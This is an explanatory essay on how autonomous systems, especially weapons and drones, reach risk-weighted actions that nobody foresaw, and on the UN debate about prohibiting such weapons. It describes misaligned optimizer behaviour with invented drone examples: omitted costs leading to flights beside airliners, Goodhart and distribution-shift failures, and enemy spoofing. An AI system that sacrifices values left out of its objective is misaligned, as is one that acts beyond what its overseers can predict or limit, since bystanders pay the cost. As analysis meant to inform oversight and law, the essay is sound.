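# Unforeseen risk calculations in autonomous systems: prediction, understanding and accountability

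## What it means for a machine to calculate risk

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Suppose an army sends such a machine, a pilotless cargo aircraft, to resupply a cut-off outpost, with the goal of arriving quickly and avoiding enemy fire. The software compares thousands of routes and picks one that runs low over a hospital. It scores that route best because enemy gunners tend to hold their fire there. Neither the engineers who built the aircraft nor the officer who launched it had considered this route.

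Nothing in the aircraft has broken, the arithmetic is right and the code ran as written, but people started a calculation without knowing what result it would produce. The same can happen with self-driving cars, aircraft controls and software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers and networks with little supervision. Most of the literature, though, concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those steps. States have argued about these weapons for years in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

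### The parts of a risk calculation

A system calculates risk when it ranks actions by combining how likely their outcomes are with how bad those outcomes would be. It needs estimated probabilities, a cost function, and a rule for combining them.

For the cargo aircraft, the probabilities include the chance that gunfire hits it on a given route, or that headwinds delay it by an hour. These probabilities can be wrong. They come from sensors, maps and records of earlier flights, and often from other software that learned them from data, so there may be no table of values that an engineer entered and can look up.

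The cost function is the set of numbers that represent how bad each outcome is. Losing the aircraft might count as far worse than arriving late. Programmers choose these numbers, and whatever they leave out counts as zero. Nobody gave the aircraft a number for drawing fire towards a hospital, so the calculation treats that outcome as if somebody had considered it and decided that it did not matter. (Many engineers work with rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, and talk of an "objective function". For present purposes this is the same thing with the sign flipped.) The danger of getting this function wrong is well known. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, borrows a definition of machine learning accidents from AI researchers in which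 the first cause listed is specifying the wrong objective function.

Then comes the combining rule. The usual one is expected cost, the average cost of an action with each outcome weighted by its probability:

expected cost of action *a* = sum over all outcomes *o* of (probability of *o* if the system does *a*) × (cost of *o*)

The system calculates the expected cost of every action under consideration and takes the action with the lowest. A more cautious designer might instead use tail risk, the average cost over a stated worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A route that is nearly always fast but very occasionally ends in disaster can have a low expected cost and a high tail risk, so two aircraft with identical probabilities and cost functions may choose different routes if they follow different rules. An officer told only that the software "minimises risk" therefore learns very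 little about what it will do.

### Written rules and worked-out actions

Many machines that act alone do not calculate risk. Their programmers chose the action in advance, for example to attack anything whose radar return matches a given signature. UNIDIR's 2016 paper calls such systems automated, because they follow prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. It distinguishes them from autonomous systems, which assess their surroundings and select actions in pursuit of goals that people have specified. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), finds no clear technical distinction between the two and uses "autonomous" for both.

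*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and intelligence as its ability to determine the best course of action. A weapon can have a great deal of autonomy and almost no intelligence, as most weapons in service did when the Red Cross surveyed them. The Red Cross cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting, 49 of which could select and attack targets without human intervention. It adds that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rule-based software. For weapons at least, unforeseen risk calculations were therefore mostly a concern about future systems.

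Some of this is now in use in an advisory role. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Agent Network" that the United States Department of War launched in June 2026, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. A person still chooses among the options, but agents of this general kind pursue an assigned goal without step-by-step instructions, which makes them very different from the radar rule.

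A machine can get from a goal to an action in two main ways. One is search, in which software called a planner looks for the action its risk calculation ranks best. The planner starts from a model of the situation, generates candidate actions, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes with the cost function, and keeps the lowest-scoring plan it has found. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible plans, and a good planner discards most of them without examining them. No programmer has reviewed the rest either, so the route over the hospital came as a surprise even though it was among the possible plans from the start.

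The other way is training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The programmers build a practice environment, usually a simulation, and decide what earns reward. The system acts, at first more or less at random. After each attempt, the training procedure slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that actions that earned more reward become more likely in similar situations. This repeats for perhaps millions of attempts, and the result is a mapping from situations to actions.

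The definition of a risk calculation applies only loosely to trained systems. A planner weighs outcomes as it decides, using a cost function that people can read. A trained system may have no separate weighing step. Likelihoods and costs shaped its parameters during training, and when it acts, it produces no record of possible outcomes that anyone could inspect afterwards. Designers also combine the two methods, for instance by having a planner search while a trained component estimates how good each resulting position is.

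Such machines are still programmed, in the sense that everything they do follows from what people made. People wrote the search or training procedure, picked the goal, and assigned values to the outcomes or failed to. Given the same inputs, a planner returns the same plan unless someone has built in randomness, but nobody wrote that plan. Similarly, someone who writes a routine for long division determines the answer to every problem it will ever solve, but has looked at almost none of them. A manufacturer's claim that its product "only does what we programmed it to do" can therefore be true without helping a commander predict what the product will do.

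### Predicting an action, predicting a pattern, understanding the reasons

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can grasp why it does it. People who worry about autonomous systems often treat "unpredictable" and "black box" as the same complaint. *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for a UNIDIR study, described "significant ambiguity" about what either predictability or understandability meant for an intelligent system. The study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), starts from the idea that an AI system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A black box is a failure of understandability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) quotes the study's description of it as a system "for which we know the inputs and outputs but can't see the process".

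Prediction and understanding can exist without each other. A family may know that their old boiler bangs twice every morning, ten minutes after the heating comes on, without knowing why. Anyone watching a lottery machine can see how the air jets throw the balls about and how one drops into the tube, but nobody can predict tonight's numbers.

The lottery machine also shows that "predictable" can refer to a single outcome or to an overall pattern. No one can predict a single draw, but over many thousands of draws each ball will predictably come up about equally often. A chess program is a more telling example because it plans. A casual player can be nearly certain that the program will win but cannot forecast its next move. A player who could reliably forecast its moves would be about as good as the program. There are therefore three questions to ask about an autonomous system: whether people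 can predict each action, whether they can predict the overall pattern, and whether they can understand the reasons. People underneath an aircraft care about what it will do on that flight, which a test report on overall patterns may not cover.

People disagree about how far prediction can get without understanding. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that users need sufficient understanding of a system because without it they lose predictability. The family with the boiler can predict the banging without knowing its cause, but only while nothing changes. If a plumber replaces a valve, they can't tell whether the banging will stop, whereas somebody who knew the cause could work it out. Predictions from past behaviour are reliable only while the future resembles the past, which is hard to count on in war.

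Reliability is also confused with both. The ICRC report treats it as a measure of how often a system fails, and gives the anti-personnel landmine as an example. A mine may go off every time something heavy enough steps on it, which makes it reliable. Its process is also predictable, since everyone knows what sets it off, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The report calls this predictability in a narrow sense, of the process, without predictability in the broad sense, of the outcome. Conversely, *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary based on the concerns of an international expert panel, points out that a failure can be predictable.

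The landmine calculates no risk, so it shows that some of the unpredictability of autonomous weapons comes from their surroundings and would exist even with the simplest rule. According to the Red Cross, complex software, especially machine learning, adds uncertainty about the process to the uncertainty about the outcome. Arguments about autonomous weapons become confused when one side is discussing the surroundings and the other is discussing the software.

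A surprising action can also be correct. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) apply what they call the predictability problem to both correct and incorrect outcomes. For them, an outcome is unpredictable if people could not foresee it when they deployed the system, even if it follows logically from how the system works. The cargo aircraft's route, for example, follows logically but would still have astonished everyone.

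### Who knows what at the moment of use

The people behind the machine fall into two groups, programmers and commanders. For questions of responsibility, programmers include everyone who designs, codes, trains or tests the machine. The commander decides to deploy it on a mission and sets its operating limits, meaning where and when it may act, against what types of target, and how many times. This division is a simplification. Spazian and colleagues describe a longer chain that includes political leaders, operators and military advisers, and they note that people make many of the critical decisions well before anyone switches the weapon on.

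When an autonomous system is used, its programmers know, or can look up, its cost function, how they trained it and how it performed in tests, but they don't know where it is going that day. The commander knows the ground, the enemy and the purpose of the mission, but has probably never seen the cost function. The sensor readings that tip the calculation, such as a warm engine or a gap in radar cover, arrive after both groups have done their part. According to the ICRC report, the user who activates an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the attack will happen.

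Understandability also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites Jenna Burrell's category of opacity as technical illiteracy, in which only people with the right training can understand a system's workings. A planner may be opaque to the commander but fairly clear to the engineer who wrote it, in which case better training or a decent briefing would help the commander.

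That remedy does not work for the largest trained models. Richard and colleagues report that even the developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, cannot interpret the systems' internal mechanisms and have to rely on observing how the systems respond to selected inputs. They add that an agent which keeps a memory between sessions is not the same system from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. The commander therefore cannot assume that anyone at the company understands such a system, and the system in use may differ from the one the programmers tested.

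Some argue that states should prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or whose workings they cannot adequately understand. Others would allow these weapons if testers have first examined them thoroughly and commanders keep them within strict operating limits. A number of philosophers hold that nobody can fairly be blamed when a system causes harm by acting in a way that neither its programmers nor its commander could have foreseen, which leaves a responsibility gap. Their opponents hold that people who build or deploy a machine knowing that it may act in ways they cannot foresee are responsible for the risk they accepted.

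## How a logical calculation reaches an action no one foresaw

All four positions depend on what people could have foreseen, and that depends on where the surprise came from. An invented example shows the main ways a surprise can arise. A drone has to carry medicine to a clinic, and its planner compares three options. Route A crosses ground within range of enemy guns and has a 10% chance of losing the drone, for which the programmers set a penalty of 100. Route B passes over a busy road and has a 1% chance of a crash, with a penalty of 300 because the drone might hit somebody. Option C is to wait until the guns have moved, with a guaranteed penalty of 5 for the delay. A safe and prompt delivery has no penalty.

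The expected losses are 10 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, so the drone flies over the road. The choice follows from three multiplications, but it would surprise an officer who assumed the drone would arrive late rather than endanger drivers.

When a system does something unexpected, one test is whether it would still choose the same action if someone corrected every wrong probability in its calculation. If so, the surprise comes from how the system weighs risk, because it is making a trade-off that no person had considered. Otherwise, the wrong probabilities caused the surprise. The flight over the road results from how the system weighs risk, since the example assumes that the probabilities are correct.

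### The rule that combines the numbers

The drone flew over the road partly because its programmers told it to minimise expected cost, which in symbols is

E[Z] = Σ P(ω) × Z(ω)

where ω is an outcome, P(ω) its probability and Z(ω) its cost, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The roboticists Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that an average is the right thing to minimise when the task is dangerous. They ask whether a passenger would happily ride in an autonomous car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash. Planning for the worst case is no better, since a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

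Tail risk lies between the two. Engineers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

CVaR(Z, α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(Z, u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Here α is the fraction of outcomes counted as the worst, such as 0.05. VaR(Z, u), the value at risk, is the smallest cost z for which the probability of a cost above z is at most u. The integral adds up the costs across that worst fraction, and dividing by α gives their average.

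Gunners shoot the drone down on 10% of flights along route A, so the worst 5% of flights all end with the drone shot down, and their average loss is 100. On route B, the drone crashes on 1% of flights, with a loss of 300 each time. Crashes therefore make up one-fifth of the worst 5%, and the rest are uneventful flights, so the average loss is 60. Waiting always has a loss of 5, so a drone that ranks its options by tail risk waits.

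A third approach, which engineers call a chance constraint, sets a limit on the probability of failure:

P(Z > c) ≤ δ

where c is the cost above which an outcome counts as a failure and δ is the highest probability of failure that the designer will accept. With c at 50 and δ at 2%, the limit excludes route A, and the drone then picks B as the cheaper of the remaining two. If δ is 0.5%, the drone has to wait.

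| Option | Expected cost | Average of the worst 5% | Probability of a cost above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: past the guns | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| B: over the road | 3 | 60 | 1% |
| C: wait | 5 | 5 | 0% |

A probability limit does not measure how bad a failure is. Majumdar and Pavone point out that changes in loss above the threshold do not affect it, so a crash into a bus queue counts the same as a crash into a hedge. In their example of value at risk, a similar rule, a plan with a one in five chance of a loss of ten billion ranks above a plan whose loss never exceeds 3, because the first plan's loss is very slightly smaller in the cases the rule covers. Another popular rule adds a penalty for variability to the average loss. In their example, one controller's loss is never greater than another's and is sometimes smaller, yet the rule ranks it lower because its results vary more.

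Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions that any sensible rule for assessing risk should meet. Expected cost and tail risk both meet all six, yet one sends the drone over the road and the other keeps it on the ground. Mathematics can eliminate foolish rules, but programmers still have to choose between the reasonable ones, and the commander may never learn that they made a choice.

A machine that recalculates tail risk as it operates can also reach inconsistent conclusions about the same plan. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that fails a tail-risk limit at the start but passes it from every situation the robot could reach one step later. A drone that would reject a route before take-off might therefore accept the rest of that route a minute into the flight, whatever had happened in that minute.

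### Estimates near a tipping point

The choice between B and C depends on the learned probability of a crash over the road. At 1%, the expected cost of route B is 3. At about 1.67% (5 divided by 300), it reaches 5, the cost of waiting, and above that the drone waits. An increase of about two-thirds of a percentage point in one estimate can therefore change the drone's action, so anyone predicting its choice would need to know that estimate almost exactly.

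The programmers may not know the chance of a crash that well themselves. Suppose they estimate it from records of 200 similar flights, and the true chance is 2%, so the drone should wait. By luck, the records will contain three or fewer crashes about 43% of the time. The software would then estimate the chance at 1.5% or less and send the drone over the road. If the true chance is 1%, the drone should fly, but it will wait about 14% of the time. A correct probability would prevent both errors.

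How often errors like this change a decision depends on how close the options are in value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines choices among options whose values people can only estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures for a simulated choice among three options. When the gap between neighbouring true values equalled the typical estimation error, the option that looked best was the best 73% of the time. This rose to 92% when the gap was twice the typical error. When the gap was a fifth of the typical error, it fell to 42%, not much better than picking at random.

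A system that always takes the top-scoring option will also tend to take options it has overrated, because an option can score highest either by being good or by having an estimate that happens to be too favourable. Smith and Winkler's "The Optimizer's Curse" shows that selection has this effect even if every individual estimate is unbiased. For three equally good options, the chosen option's estimate is too favourable by an average of 0.85 times the typical error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, statistical theory puts the figure at about 2 for thirty such options and nearly 5 for a million, a number that planning software routinely compares.

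### Options that nobody listed

So far a person has written down every option. If the planner instead searches all the routes its map allows, it finds option D, which is to fly close to an airliner coming in to land. Defenders hold fire near airliners, so the chance of losing the drone is only 1%. Losing it has a cost of 100, so D has an expected cost of 1, which is lower than that of the other three options.

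D has the lowest expected cost because nobody assigned a cost to endangering bystanders, as with the cargo aircraft's route over the hospital. Suppose a programmer had set the cost of hitting the airliner at 1,000,000, and the chance that a gunner fires anyway and hits it is 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of D would have been 101, ten times that of flying past the guns.

Correcting the drone's probabilities would not change its choice, because the calculation includes no probability about the airliner. The drone weighs risk in a way that no person would endorse. Its programmers made a mistake, but it had no effect while the planner compared only A, B and C, because none of those options goes near an airliner. Testers could have run those three options for years without finding anything wrong.

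Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect this kind of result. In their model, people care about several features of the world but give a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could improve its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts, so it would not yet have settled. In the same way, the drone's planner can reduce the airliner's safety to protect the drone.

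Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their first result does not show that anyone is worse off, because some features may do no harm at their lowest level. Their second theorem gives conditions under which any incomplete objective, if a machine pursues it for long enough, leaves people worse off than when they started. Roughly, no feature can grow or shrink without limit while people remain as well off as before, and the omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. They give the example of a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, but ignores diversity and the well-being of the community. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls, so an early test of the site would show an improvement.

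A better search is more likely to find something like D. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. In its model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". For example, a software agent that maintains the code for an electricity grid would do little damage if it acted at random, because it would need considerable skill even to write a change that the engineers would accept. Similarly, a drone with a weak planner is safe because it never finds the route beside the airliner.

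Their proof assumes an agent that knows its true environment and finds the best plan for it. No existing drone is close to this, so the proof is better evidence about what happens as planners improve than about how dangerous they are now. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount gives results that are both useful and safe.

A more cautious rule, based on tail risk, gives less protection than it seems to. The tail risk of D is 20, so a drone using this rule still waits. But the rule rejects D only because the drone might be lost. If the chance of losing the drone beside an airliner were 0.2% instead of 1%, the tail risk of D would be 4, and the drone would choose D under this rule too. Neither rule's calculation includes harm to the airliner. Designers can forbid flight near airliners, but they must first foresee that a drone might fly there.

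A calculation can also include a factor but give it a slightly wrong value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine that gets a large reward for reaching its final goal and a small one for an intermediate step that is useful only for getting there. In the paper's main example, a machine that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate step. Reaching the goal would bring one large reward but then keep the machine in an ordinary state for a very long time, which would lower its average. Similarly, a drone whose programmers gave it a small reward for being near the clinic might circle the building without ever landing.

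Search also makes estimation errors worse, and how much worse depends on how extreme the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the simplest case, in which a machine maximises a score equal to the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing the highest scores does little harm. If huge errors are more common than hugely good options, a higher score among the best-scoring options tends to go with a worse result. For a route planner, a huge error might be a gap in the map that makes a valley full of power lines look like open air. Out of a million routes, the planner will tend to pick one of the few that go through the gap.

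Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards what seemed plausible beforehand. A planner that used them would lower its rating of a new route that looked excellent but had little data behind it. This would help with the valley but not with the airliner, because the calculation contains no estimate of danger to the airliner to adjust.

### When conditions differ from the training data

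Suppose the 1% chance of a crash on route B was estimated from summer flights, but the drone now has to fly in freezing fog, where the true chance is 4%. The true expected cost of route B is then 12, which is worse than flying past the guns. But the planner still calculates 3, so the drone still picks B. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used. More records of summer flights would not help, because they would only make the estimate for summer more precise.

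In most military uses, a system will normally meet conditions that its training examples did not cover. A common training method shows the software many labelled examples and adjusts it until its predictions match the labels. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* notes that this method assumes the examples are comprehensive and representative of the place where the system will operate, and that this assumption rarely holds in defence. Data from a future war cannot be collected in advance. With a planner, an engineer who knew about the fog could find the 1% figure and change it. A system trained from end to end may contain no such number. It produces an action in fog just as it does in sunshine, and its output does not show that the conditions are unfamiliar unless its designers have added a check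 for this.

Search can also create the shift by itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), drawing on earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguishes several ways in which maximising an imperfect measure goes wrong. The mildest is like choosing basketball players by height alone, when height is only loosely related to skill. In a more severe form, which the paper calls "extremal", pursuing high scores pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal are related at all. This is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes more powerful.

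Option D probably belongs in the extremal category. The belief that gunners hold fire near airliners comes from watching airliners that had no drone beside them. There are no records of what gunners do once drones start to use airliners as cover. So the drone's 1% may be badly wrong, as well as beside the point because it leaves out a danger.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness (a tendency to fail outside familiar conditions) is a design problem and not an operator problem, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. This is true of the training data, which the commander cannot change, but it oversimplifies the case of the fog. The programmers know that the training flights were in summer, and the commander can see the fog. Foreseeing the crash requires both facts, so whether anyone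 foresees it depends on whether the programmers passed on what they knew.

### Enemies and other machines

Enemy gunners who notice that supply drones fly beside airliners can wait under the approach path. They might also broadcast a false airliner signal over an empty valley and shoot down any drone that comes to shelter beside it. UNIDIR lists this sort of deception, called spoofing, among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons, along with jamming and "behavioural hacking". The drone's calculation is still logical, but the enemy has supplied a false input. The drone would choose differently if it had true information, so its choice is an error, though one the enemy caused deliberately.

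UNIDIR remarks that a commander would presumably not want friendly autonomous weapons to act too predictably if this made them easier to counter. Ideally, a drone's own side could predict its actions while the enemy could not, but this requires its own side to know something the enemy cannot learn by watching it. A commander who has never seen the drone's cost function is in much the same position as the enemy, and may have observed fewer of its flights than the enemy has.

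An enemy can also influence how much the machine decides. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. Jamming therefore helps determine when a person stops choosing the targets, and the commander may not know in advance which attacks the software will carry out alone.

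An army's own machines can surprise it without any deception. Suppose it launches thirty of the medicine drones in the same minute. They run the same software on the same data, so they all choose route B. The 1% chance of a crash applied to one drone above the road, but thirty get in each other's way and alarm the drivers, which makes a crash more likely. Each drone's calculation would have been correct if it had flown alone. The fault is an error in the probability, but a test of a single drone would never reveal it, and an engineer who took one apart afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

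The usual comparison, which UNIDIR also draws, is with "flash crashes" in financial markets, where trading programs reacted to one another in ways nobody intended and their speed made things worse. Some experts fear a "flash war" between autonomous weapons. UNIDIR explains the danger by tight coupling, in which there is no slack between the parts of a system, so what happens in one part directly affects the next. People may then have no time to step in, or may not see what is happening, because feedback loops can remain invisible to operators who do not suspect they exist. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could work.

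### Learning after deployment

So far, the drone's software has not changed since it left the factory. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), the defence researcher Ayeza Areej contrasts such static systems, which learn from fixed training data, with continual learning systems, which keep updating from new data after deployment. Most AI systems are static, and developers can test them in known scenarios to find their weaknesses before anyone relies on them. She argues that a continual learning system's certification may lose its meaning once the system meets conditions that were absent from the tests.

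The invented drone could reach an unforeseen action without a single mistaken update. The cautious version ranks options by tail risk, and whenever testers offered it option D, it waited. It estimated the danger to itself on D at 1%, based on one loss in 100 flights. Suppose it then receives flight records from other drones, which use expected cost and fly beside airliners every day. After a little over 300 more flights without a loss, its estimate falls below 0.25%. The tail risk of D drops below 5, the cost of waiting, so the cautious drone flies beside an airliner too, although nobody has changed its goal, cost function or rule.

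In this story the drone's knowledge has improved, because the route really is safer for drones than the early records suggested. But its calculation leaves out the risk to the airliner's passengers. This omission went unnoticed under the old estimate, and with the new one the drone makes a trade-off between itself and the passengers that the tested version never made. Designers normally limit how far a learning system can stray by fixing its goal and letting only its methods change. That would not prevent this behavior, because flying beside an airliner is a method, and it serves the goal of delivering medicine very well.

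Enemies can also exploit a system's ability to learn. According to the Homeland Security Newswire essay, they can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. The gunners in the example could hold fire for a few months, let the drones learn that flying near airliners is safe, and then start shooting. In this case the drones' new estimate would be wrong, and their new behaviour would be an error the enemy had taught them.

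No confirmed example has turned up of a weapon in service that keeps learning in use. This is weak evidence that none exists, since an army that had one would have little reason to announce it. The essay describes two reports from 2026. In one, ten Ukrainian drones lost their communications link and reportedly identified and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. In the other, a Russian drone with an onboard AI chip and apparently no antenna killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Areej states that neither is a case of military AI adapting to battlefield data, and offers them as signs that people are already handing parts of the targeting process to machines. Makers can also retrain a static weapon between missions and send out an update, which changes its behaviour just as much, but a person then decides when the change happens and can test the new version first.

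## The case for prohibiting weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

An officer who orders an attack has to judge beforehand how much harm it may do to civilians. If the weapon may act in ways nobody foresaw, the officer may have no basis for that judgement. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and a growing number of states therefore want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others.

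Supporters of a prohibition do not all agree on which weapons it should cover. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), an explainer from a Turkish news outlet. The Red Cross also wants to prohibit weapons that target people, but its other category is unpredictable weapons, as Anews reported in November 2026. A person who watches a weapon on a screen and can stop it in time has some control over it, even without knowing what it will do next. But when nobody is watching, control consists of whatever the commander decided before launch, and those decisions are only as good as the predictions they were based on.

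### From the duty to judge to the prohibition

The argument begins with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A weapon cannot carry out the commander's duty to judge the attack, however well it calculates risk.

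Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, set out what this duty involves. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and those expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires the people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the targets are military, to take feasible precautions against harming civilians, and not to launch the attack if they expect excessive harm. Under both articles, whether an attack is lawful depends on what people can expect when they decide, so an attack can be unlawful even if it turns out well.

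With an autonomous weapon, the commander makes this decision before launch, and the facts may change before the strike. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before the strike. A commander who knew where the weapon would search could allow for this, perhaps by limiting the search to ten minutes. A commander who cannot foresee the weapon's effects cannot weigh or limit them, so launching it is unlawful even if it destroys a tank and hurts nobody else.

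Supporters of a prohibition hold that a good average record does not change this. Suppose that over 100 missions an autonomous weapon harms no civilians on 98 and kills 30 on each of the other two, while a crewed aircraft would kill one civilian on every mission. The autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians in total, 60 compared with 100, but the law applies to each attack separately. An officer sending the aircraft can weigh one death against the value of the target, while an officer launching the autonomous weapon does not know whether that mission will harm no civilians or kill 30, and perhaps no target in the campaign would justify 30 deaths.

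A critic can answer that the officer does have an expectation, 0.6 deaths per mission, and that the Protocol tells attackers to weigh expected harm. This is a fair reply on the duty to weigh harm, but a weaker one on the separate duty to limit effects, because knowing the average gives the officer no way to keep the harm below 30 deaths. The reply also assumes that the 100 missions resemble today's. If they took place over desert and today's target is in a town, 0.6 is not an estimate of today's harm. The claim that a weapon can be unlawful however well it performs on average is therefore most convincing when its record comes from different conditions, and much less convincing when it has a long record in the same conditions without a disaster.

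### The wording in the UN talks

States have tried to write this argument into law under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the Convention's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed working on a voluntary code of conduct instead, but its proposal received little support.

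In 2023 the parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts the more modest task of agreeing on the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Much of the discussion followed what SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL and set limits and requirements for the rest. SIPRI notes that states still disagreed about which weapons and uses belonged in which tier.

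The group's draft of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of these weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. A commander who can foresee the effects but cannot limit them would be barred from launching the weapon. Because the test depends on the circumstances, the same weapon might be legal at sea and illegal in a city. The prohibition covers only use, but a separate clause would stop states from making or acquiring weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully.

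Most of the draft's practical measures are weaker because they are worded as things states "should" do. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

By July 2026, paragraph 32 of the draft prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. According to the ICRC's working paper, paragraph 39(c) also required the operation of the system itself to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted states to keep both provisions, and argued that together they put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

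In the last week, on 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms of paragraph 39 as agreed concepts in IHL or as having a shared meaning, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He tried to keep the paragraph by adding explanations. He also deleted the paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" there because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

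The group adopted its report by consensus the following night. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer included references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. The organization blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text.

The group dropped the explicit demand that the machine itself be predictable, but the prohibition based on effects appears to have survived. The chair mentioned no change to paragraph 32 when he went through his main revisions on 3 September. The next day, a few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate listed paragraph 32 among the clauses "expressed as must", according to the United Nations transcript. This suggests that the wording had changed from "it is prohibited to use" to something like "must not be used".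 Presenting the report a week later, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand the anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch does not include the prohibition among the losses, and it lists restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law among the report's good points.

It also agreed on a definition covering weapons and other equipment that, "operating together", can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari points out a difficulty with networks in which one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a launcher elsewhere may fire. Because these roles can change from one attack to the next,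 Sari concludes that people cannot always tell in advance which combination of parts counts as the weapon. In such cases, a commander who has to anticipate the weapon's effects would not know beforehand what it consists of.

The report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Support for negotiations had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the Convention, ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By September there were 76 states, including 70 parties, a majority of the Convention's members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

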